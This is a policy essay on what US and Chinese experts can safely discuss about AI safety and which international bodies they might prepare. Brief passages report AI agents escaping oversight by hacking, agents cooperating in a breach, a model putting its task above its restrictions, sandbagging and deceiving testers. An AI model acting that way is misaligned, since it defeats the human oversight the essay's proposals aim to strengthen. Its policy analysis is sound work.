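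They should not say which level an unreleased model has reached. Since L3 means that a model matches the best closed systems, an engineer who said that DeepSeek's next model was L3 for cyberattacks would reveal its capability almost exactly. Sharing the framework passes both questions, but sharing an unreleased model's level fails the second.

### Safety methods that make models more useful

Some safety methods fail the first question because they also improve the model. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and more helpful to its users. The basic method has been public for years, so discussing it reveals nothing new, but an unpublished improvement could be valuable to a rival.

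Governments have shared safety technology selectively before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

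Guest and Williams look for methods in AI that are similarly easy to separate from capability. They suggest anomaly detection, which spots when a system behaves strangely, and "power aversion", which discourages a system from acquiring money or influence it doesn't need. A power-averse model may even be less capable, so a rival gains little by copying the method. Both suggestions still seem sound, although participants could reveal something about a secret model by describing how either method worked on it.

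Their third suggestion, multi-agent safety, is less convincing now. It covers harm caused by AI systems interacting with one another, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. The subject has become more urgent since the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents joined an attack. Guest and Williams thought it low-risk because it improves how systems interact, not the systems themselves, but when hundreds of agents can work as a team, better interaction is itself a capability. It would be safer to discuss how to detect and stop harmful cooperation between agents than how to make them cooperate well.

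### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Guest and Williams divide dangerous capabilities into two groups. Offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons, help someone attack others. Evasive capabilities would help an AI system escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself onto a server that its developer doesn't control.

Tests of offensive capabilities are riskier to share, because a good test is designed to bring out the most that a model can do. Testers may adjust a model or change its instructions until the dangerous ability appears, so describing the test partly explains how to obtain the ability. Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example of how closely testing and improvement are linked. Telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The instruction is useful to testers, and developers have since built it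 into some products. A scored test also gives anyone who wants a more dangerous model something to aim for.

Evasive capabilities are harder to turn against another country. A government has little use for a model that escapes its control, and both governments would be safer if each could detect such a model. Guest and Williams therefore think participants could share even unpublished advice on testing for evasion. They admit that some of this work, such as METR's tests of whether models can copy themselves, might help people build better agents generally.

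The distinction between evasive and offensive skills became less clear in 2026, when the OpenAI agents escaped oversight by breaking into computers. Instructions for testing whether a model can break out of a secure environment might now also be instructions for testing whether it can hack. It is probably safer to discuss behaviour that requires no break-in, such as deliberately doing badly on a test or hiding what the model has done. Participants can also discuss how much access auditors need and who should pay them, since neither question depends on what the tests contain.

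### Two other lists of topics

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents to find where the two countries already agree, but did not assess which topics were safe to discuss. They found less agreement on how to govern AI than on its risks. Overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. It was moderate on evaluations, red teaming and outside audits, and weak on risk assessments.

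One of the five practices with the highest support among Western experts had only weak overlap between the two countries. The countries also differed on practices rated as having moderate overlap. American documents emphasized the independence of outside auditors, while Chinese documents presented them mainly as an option for companies that couldn't do the work themselves. A Track II group that agreed on "third-party audits" without discussing this difference would overestimate how much it had agreed on.

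Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a separate forum for each kind of topic:

- **Governments** should discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals.
- **Standards bodies** should work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products.
- **Industry groups** should include Chinese companies in work on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content.
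- **Track II dialogues** should take up newer ideas, such as registering powerful models, setting thresholds based on computing power, and using AI to test AI.

They caution that agreement on a topic doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss. Nor does agreement make a topic safe to discuss. A more reliable model is also more useful, so the advice on reliability could run into the problem that Guest and Williams describe. Limiting the work to standards helps, because a standard can set the level of reliability a product must reach without revealing how to reach it.

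Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly at Western institutions, looked at technical cooperation more broadly, including joint research. They asked whether work in four areas could cause four kinds of harm. It might advance the most powerful AI everywhere or help a rival catch up. It might also expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Guest and Williams don't consider the last two harms. The group's answers are expert judgements, supported by examples but not by measurements.

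They judged cooperation to be less challenging in two of the areas. One is verification, which means confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Verification mostly checks facts that somebody already knows, so it rarely makes AI more capable. Inspectors might still learn too much about a data centre, and a rival could build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it cheat. Developing the tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws would reduce the second danger. The other area is protocols, or written procedures such as safety frameworks. These record what both sides already know, although governments and companies sometimes steer international standards towards their own interests.

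Shared infrastructure and evaluations looked harder. Computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models, and joint testing may require access to a partner's systems. But Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out either area, and they think rivals could cooperate at fairly low risk on making tests more reliable or on a common set of test questions.

### Where the lists agree

| Topic | Guest and Williams | Siddiqui and colleagues | Bucknall and colleagues |
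|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, thresholds and standards | Lower risk | Recommended for several forums | Among the easier areas |
| Making tests rigorous and reliable | Lower risk | Recommended for product safety | Lower-risk part of a harder area |
| Tests of offensive capabilities | Risky to share | For governments | May expose sensitive information |
| Protecting model weights | Avoid exploitable details | Shared concern, for governments | General standards only |
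| Verifying claims about AI systems | Not listed | Not listed | Among the easier areas |

All three lists support work on common rules and thresholds, and on how to make a safety test trustworthy. In different ways, they also call for much more care with the details of offensive tests and of security around model weights. Verification appears on only one of the lists, but scientists at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety also called for research on it.

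The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three groups are not independent. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both 2025 papers, and Guest and Williams thank him for his help with theirs. He worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues.

*AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024), a China-US Focus article by Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu, two Chinese researchers at Tsinghua University, proposes talks on whether AI is reliable, controllable and explainable, and on its misuse by non-state actors. These topics fit well with the other three lists. But the article also includes unemployment, military uses of AI and the effects of rivalry between states, which those lists mostly leave out. Chinese participants may not accept an agenda that covers only the topics Western researchers consider safe.

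### What developers have published since 2024

The main examples of safety frameworks in Guest and Williams's May 2024 brief came from Anthropic and OpenAI. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Chinese companies changed more slowly. Zhipu was the only one to sign the safety commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found its language similar to that of the Seoul text, with promises on red teaming and on openness about what models can do.

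More detailed Chinese work followed in 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory applied it to seven areas of risk in the first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The four main risks in DeepSeek's December 2026 policy are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Most other frameworks cover nearly the same dangers, and several added manipulation in 2025. DeepSeek's inclusion of manipulation is a real change, because Siddiqui and colleagues had found little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability.

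Chinese developers have been slower to put these ideas into practice, or at least to show that they have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that they knew about dangerous-capability tests but had not systematically adopted them. The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had published results by the day of release.

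That count may miss tests the companies ran privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but American practice is uneven too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe.

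The xAI result also shows the risk of relying on what companies say. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's safety framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answers. Eight months later, xAI failed the institute's broader assessment. The two reviews measured different things, but a Track II group that compared only frameworks would have missed the problems behind the failing grade.

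Outside testing in China is growing, though its results are often hard to use. The state think tank CAICT tested 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA, a network that is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. At the time, its main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not appear to be set up to test models itself. In November 2026, Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reported that Fangcun had independently assessed a new DeepSeek model. The assessment found large improvements, but also cases where the model prioritized finishing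 its task over following its restrictions. Fangcun sells safety services, so it has an interest in finding that such tests are necessary.

China has gone further than the United States in making some practices compulsory. Rules from May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune. American participants could ask how companies are meeting this requirement and what regulators accept as proof. The answers would help any country considering a similar rule and need not reveal how capable anyone's agents are.

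### Whether the safest topics are the least useful

Guest and Williams say repeatedly that talks on risks would be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. They deliberately leave open how much safety benefit would justify a given amount of leakage. Their test can show that a conversation is harmless, but not whether participants would learn anything from it.

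How much a group loses by avoiding secrets depends on why a safety practice is missing. If developers don't know how to do something, such as reliably contain the newest agents, the best evidence probably comes from failures inside companies, and public documents may leave out the details an engineer needs. A group that can discuss only published research will be behind on the problems that worry its members most.

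But many developers already know about the five practices and don't follow them consistently. The obstacles are cost, delay and the fear that a competitor will skip the same step. Participants can discuss all three without revealing secrets. An engineer could explain why her company publishes test results months after a launch, and what would persuade it to publish them beforehand. If each side learned that the other would accept a common minimum, both might find the expense and delay easier to accept. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had this kind of problem in mind when it called an effective system of evaluation crucial to China's hopes of making frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation.

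Organisers can also make more topics safe to discuss. A company can publish an account of an accident and then discuss it, as OpenAI now can with its report on the Hugging Face breach. Participants can remove model names from their results, as CAICT does, although a small group may guess them. They could also use a model whose weights are already public. An American team and a Chinese team could each run the same test for deception on a downloaded copy, then meet to find out why their results differed. They would learn whether they mean the same thing by a failed test, and they would reveal little about capabilities because anyone can measure what a published model can do.

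The people needed for this already know one another. Singapore AISI lists Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chris Meserole as members of the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Meserole helped start the Brookings dialogue and now works for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

None of this would be enough for the most urgent cyber and biological threats. To stop an attack in progress, defenders may need to know which flaw a model has found, and that information is secret for good reason. Governments are better placed to share it because they can weigh the risk and disclose a capability deliberately, whereas Guest and Williams warn about unintended disclosure.

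## Preparing international institutions, including an IPCC-style body for AI

Track II participants can compare safety tests or draft a definition, but they can't inspect a data centre or require a government to answer their questions. Those powers require an institution with a mandate from governments. Advocates of informal talks often argue that participants can prepare such institutions. Their usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

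### How the IPCC works

The IPCC had 195 member governments in early 2024. Their representatives make the main decisions in plenary sessions and elect a bureau to guide the scientific work.

The scientists who write the reports are volunteers. Hundreds serve as lead authors, hundreds more contribute on particular points, and thousands review the drafts. Authors assess published research and do no new research for the IPCC. They use a fixed vocabulary to show how sure they are of each finding. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC (2024) calls its reports policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may explain the probable effects of a choice, but they don't tell governments which choice to make.

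Outside scientists review the first draft of a report, and governments join them in reviewing the second. According to MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, the authors have to consider every criticism and justify their changes in writing.

Governments then endorse the result, scrutinizing some texts more closely than others. The short summary for policymakers needs "approval", the strictest level, in which delegates go through the text line by line until the participating governments agree. The authors attend so that, as the IPCC explains, any change stays consistent with the underlying report. A delegate can push for softer wording, but shouldn't be able to insert a claim that the research doesn't support. Delegates go section by section through the report that combines a cycle's findings. They give the long underlying reports "acceptance", which means that they consider the text comprehensive,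 objective and balanced but haven't negotiated its wording.

The IPCC's assessments give negotiators at the UN climate conferences a common scientific starting point. The IPCC can't make policy, however, and governments are free to do less than the science suggests.

### How scientists' meetings led to it

In October 1985 the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations Environment Programme and an international federation of scientific unions held a conference of climate scientists in Villach, Austria. The scientists concluded that it was "no longer a good assumption" to plan investments as if the climate would stay stable. According to the International Science Council, the federation's successor, they also called, for the first time, for scientists and policymakers to work together on alternative policies.

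The Villach scientists wanted a task force and regular assessments of the evidence. The three organisations responded by appointing a small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which ran workshops and wrote reports on what the science meant for policy. Someone who was then trying to interest governments in the problem has since written, for the Environmental Defense Fund, that the group's main accomplishment was perhaps to provide "official auspices".

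The IPCC was a new body rather than an expansion of the advisory group. In June 1988, scientists and others at a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*, the Reagan administration feared more such statements from independent scientists and was also wary of a body controlled by the WMO or another part of the United Nations. The administration and some other governments preferred a new group controlled directly by representatives appointed by each government. The WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC later that year.

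Expert meetings came first and made climate change hard for governments to ignore, but governments created the IPCC partly to control the experts' advice. People who hope to start an AI institution should likewise expect governments to take over the task and reject their design. Governments created the IPCC only three years after the Villach meeting, but scientists had been continuously measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958, so the evidence was much older than the campaign.

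### Whether the model suits AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The argument is that governments have to make decisions about AI based on conflicting evidence that few of them can judge. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

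The United States and China have plenty of experts, so they would benefit in a different way. If both governments approved the same sentence about the danger of losing control of AI, each would know what the other had accepted, and two rivals need that common knowledge before either can safely be careful. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that line-by-line approval makes governments active participants in the IPCC's work and gives them ownership of the content. Scientists can't produce that effect by signing a statement at a private meeting.

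One objection is that the IPCC is too slow. It publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. The trend may not last that long, but a five-year-old account of what AI can do would be of little use even if it doesn't.

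An AI body could work faster by writing shorter reports on narrower questions. The UN panel finished its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting. That speed leaves less time for checking. The panel describes its report as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas IPCC authors get outside criticism before they publish.

Another difficulty, and probably the hardest objection to answer, is that companies hold much of the best evidence. Climate scientists can usually get temperature records and satellite data, but AI scientists who rely on published research may know nothing about the newest models, because companies often publish safety results late or not at all. An AI panel could invite company researchers to contribute, or ask governments to obtain test results for it. But if the panel had both American and Chinese members, sharing this evidence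 could reveal secret capabilities to a rival. Each country's testing body could share its conclusions and keep the raw results, though the other country's experts would then have to take those conclusions on trust.

Government approval can also weaken findings. In 2023 delegates spent a week reviewing the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, and EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. Washington and Beijing would presumably have at least as much influence over an AI panel, and both have companies to protect. Their influence could start well before the final session. *Politics of Approval*, a study of how governments shape IPCC texts, traces government influence back to the election of the bureau, the outline of the report and the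 choice of authors.

Defenders of government approval can point out that the authors are in the room. Delegates also don't only cut text, since summaries tend to grow during government review and approval, by 17 to 53% across recent assessments, but a longer summary can still make weaker claims. A better argument for approval is that a diplomat may find a cautious sentence both governments have approved more useful than a bold one the governments can ignore.

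Finally, AI experts agree less than climate scientists did. The scientists at Villach agreed that rising concentrations of greenhouse gases would warm the planet, whereas AI researchers still dispute whether, and how soon, a system could escape control with catastrophic results. But an assessment doesn't need full consensus. IPCC authors grade their certainty and note where the literature supports several views. An AI panel could report that models sometimes deceive their testers, and that experts disagree about how far this could go. A clear account of the disagreement would make it harder for a government to pick whichever expert supports its policy, as governments could during the dispute over missile defence.

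### What already exists

Two bodies now do part of what an IPCC for AI would do. The older one is the International AI Safety Report, which 30 governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first full edition. It followed an interim version and came out in January 2025, before a summit in Paris, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. A shorter update came out in October 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

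The report covers general-purpose AI and its risks, so it is closer to the concerns of US–China safety dialogues than a survey of AI's effects on society would be. It is a publication rather than an organisation, so it has no member governments that meet to approve the text, and it continues only as long as governments are willing to back another edition.

The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Minkara recounts that the panel grew out of a recommendation by an expert advisory body set up by the UN Secretary-General, so here too an official institution began with expert advice. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They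 publish an annual report, which must not prescribe policy, and shorter briefs when they see a need.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | WMO and UNEP, 1988 | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| **Members** | Governments | None, only a chair and invited experts | 40 experts |
| **Government approval of the text** | Line by line for summaries | No | No |
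| **Full reports** | Every five to seven years | Yearly so far | Yearly, the first due in 2027 |

Neither AI body needs governments to approve its findings. This makes their work faster and more independent, but it also leaves the American and Chinese governments free to disown any finding they dislike.

The terms of reference also limit each nationality to two members of the UN panel. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warns that the limit may exclude world-class talent. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer of the United States and Haitao Song and Jian Wang of China hold four of the 40 seats, although the panel says that companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The limit is fair to other countries, which the models also affect, but it leaves the panel with few members from the countries where companies build them.

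The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It could not draw confident conclusions about how much AI helps terrorists or criminals use biological weapons, or about how well existing rules work. The report reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and its report cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence, so agreement between the two reports is less independent than it looks.

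The United States and China take opposite positions on the UN's AI panel. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one on the appointment of its members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, the Inquirer reports.

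China supported the panel and asked that it treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". Many developing countries want this too, with good reason. But the more the panel's reports cover access to AI, the less room they have for catastrophic risk, and without American government support the panel may depend more on the countries that do support it. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

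American opposition to international bodies extends beyond AI. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and agreements. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC. It also includes the UN University, whose staff helped to edit the AI panel's report. An organiser who proposes "an IPCC for AI" in Washington is therefore presenting it as a copy of a body the administration has just rejected.

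### What is left for Track II to seed

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, so Track II participants no longer need to argue for one. They can work on what the panel leaves out. Its terms of reference exclude military AI, which the Brookings and Tsinghua teams already discuss. Those teams could publish a short account of what is publicly known about how AI fails in military systems.

A small joint assessment by American and Chinese scientists would also be useful, because Washington is unlikely to pay much attention to a UN report. The US National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterparts have met for decades to discuss nuclear weapons. A similar group could use published research in both languages to answer one narrow question, such as how reliably existing tests detect deception. The four American and Chinese members of the UN panel could take part, since they serve in a personal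 capacity. The assessment would lack the authority of an IPCC summary, but officials in both capitals could use it without endorsing the United Nations.

The panel also wants more sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and describes current venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It sees a UN platform as one promising option. The General Assembly has already created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. But hundreds of governments and organisations can't have a frank conversation in two days, so smaller private meetings would still be useful.

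### A standing incident dialogue

The most developed proposal for a US–China body comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Officials from the two countries would meet regularly, whether or not anything had gone wrong. They would do four things:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely share information about risks, incidents and domestic rules.
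3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would introduce this arrangement in stages. Existing military channels would handle physical accidents involving AI, such as a drone that fires without orders.

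Godek and Elmgren took much of this structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence chiefs signed in January 1998. Under it, naval and air officers from the two countries meet to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

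The maritime agreement's record supports this only in part. The agreement has lasted more than 25 years, but it did not prevent a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. China cancelled the maritime meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, when tension was high and the two militaries most needed them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a hotline call that the Chinese military did not connect, and argues that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. A standing dialogue is probably better at preventing misunderstandings in calm periods than at resolving a crisis.

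Navies also own their ships, whereas private companies own most of the AI systems that could cause an incident. Notification between governments will therefore work only if companies such as OpenAI notify their own governments first, which makes industry representatives more important than they would be at a maritime meeting.

Informal talks could settle many of the details. The governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 without defining "incident", and writing the definition is a good task for experts. An American group and a Chinese group could separately decide which of the same twenty published cases a government should report, then compare lists. Their disagreements would show where the definition was still unclear.

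ChinaTalk draws a warning about wording from a 2015 agreement in which the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets online with the "intent" of helping their own companies. The agreement soon failed, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A definition of an AI incident should therefore depend on effects that both sides can observe, such as an agent entering a foreign network, rather than on intent.

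Both sides should also help write the first draft. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and testing methods, but says in *AI Safety in China* that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States defined alone. Tsinghua CISS notes that the United States is shaping much of the agenda for the renewed official dialogue. Chinese experts could correct this by bringing their own draft to a private meeting.

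Only governments can decide which agency responds when the other country calls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with some role in governing frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for either testing models or talking with China about reducing risk. China has a similar problem. Governments also have to decide what classified information they will share and whether to punish companies that hide an incident.

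These decisions are difficult but don't require a treaty. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the same institute as Godek and Elmgren's report, describes a light but formal notification system as "relatively achievable". That seems right, because neither country would have to slow its AI development or accept foreign inspectors.

### An agency with inspectors

A much more ambitious proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something similar. AI inspectors might check how many chips a data centre contains, how much computing power a training run used, and whether the developer had run the required safety tests.

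An international agency can start with limited powers and gain more later, as the IAEA did. Governments set it up in 1957, but the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries came into force only in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the agency even as rivals, because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have a comparable interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals.

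The comparison is weaker on the technical side. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, but a developer can make an existing model more capable without another large training run.

Experts from both countries could work on these problems long before a government wanted an agency. They could propose thresholds for deciding which data centres and models to inspect, and design checks that reveal as little as possible about a company's methods. A company might let a team from both countries try the checks on an ordinary data centre. Membership would also need thought. An agency that included only the United States and China would miss chips in other countries, while one open to every country would take years to negotiate.

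Governments would have to decide who has the right to enter a data centre and what the penalty is for refusing entry. Trump has rejected international regulation of superintelligence, and China would have to let foreigners inspect facilities that its armed forces might also use. For now, work on inspection is useful mainly as research that a later government could use.

### The coordination body proposed at Venice

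The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 proposed an international body to bring together the national authorities responsible for AI safety. It would do more than an incident dialogue but less than an inspection agency. Members would commit to a minimum set of preparations, including registering powerful models, reporting incidents, and setting "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. They would also plan together for an AI emergency.

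The main advantage over a notification channel is that the preparations would already be in place when something went wrong. A government could look up which company to call in a register, and with a tripwire, officials would not have to argue about whether the danger was serious enough to act on. The body would also include countries other than the United States and China, and those other countries own many of the computers that a runaway agent could reach.

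The international network of AI safety institutes is something like such a body on a small scale. The United States and nine other members started it in November 2024, without China. Informal talks could explore how to connect Chinese experts with the network's work, and whether CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the institutes, could take part usefully even if it doesn't test models itself.

Participants in informal talks could also draft the tripwires. A useful tripwire needs a test, a threshold and a response. Two laboratories could check whether "a model breaks out of a standard test environment in more than one run in a hundred", whereas "a model can hack" is too vague. Experts would still have to justify that number. Participants could try the test on models with published weights before asking any company to adopt it.

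A register works only if governments legally require companies to join it, but American tests of new models are still voluntary. Governments would also have to give somebody the authority to enforce a tripwire that pauses the development of a profitable model, whichever company or country had built it.

### From a meeting to an institution

Experts can agree on terms, then assess the evidence together and draft a design, all before governments have to adopt a proposal.

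Shared terms come first because without them the two sides may not notice that they disagree. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that the two sides in the official 2024 Geneva talks "expected to have different conversations about AI". But agreeing on terms can take so long that it becomes the whole project. The Brookings dialogue and the earlier US-China talks on nuclear weapons each took years to produce a glossary.

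A joint assessment sets out what the evidence supports and where the experts disagree. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety are similar, but they are mainly calls for action by people who already share a concern. An official who doubts the danger would learn more from a paper that included the best evidence against it.

The draft design covers the body's task, members, rules and budget. Experts should offer more than one version, since governments rejected the advisory group that followed Villach and built a different body for the same purpose. Beijing would also be more likely to accept a version that Americans and Chinese wrote together than one from an American think tank.

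Most Track II efforts end before official adoption, often after producing a glossary or a statement. The "black box" seismic stations of the 1960s, for example, never became part of a treaty. Adoption depends on things participants don't control, such as a leader who wants an agreement or an agency willing to run the new body.

Governments acted when they had their own reasons to. In 1988 the Reagan administration wanted to contain independent scientists, and in 2026 the Hugging Face breach made an incident channel more attractive to both Washington and Beijing. Experts can't predict such moments, but they can have a draft ready. They do know that the General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027.
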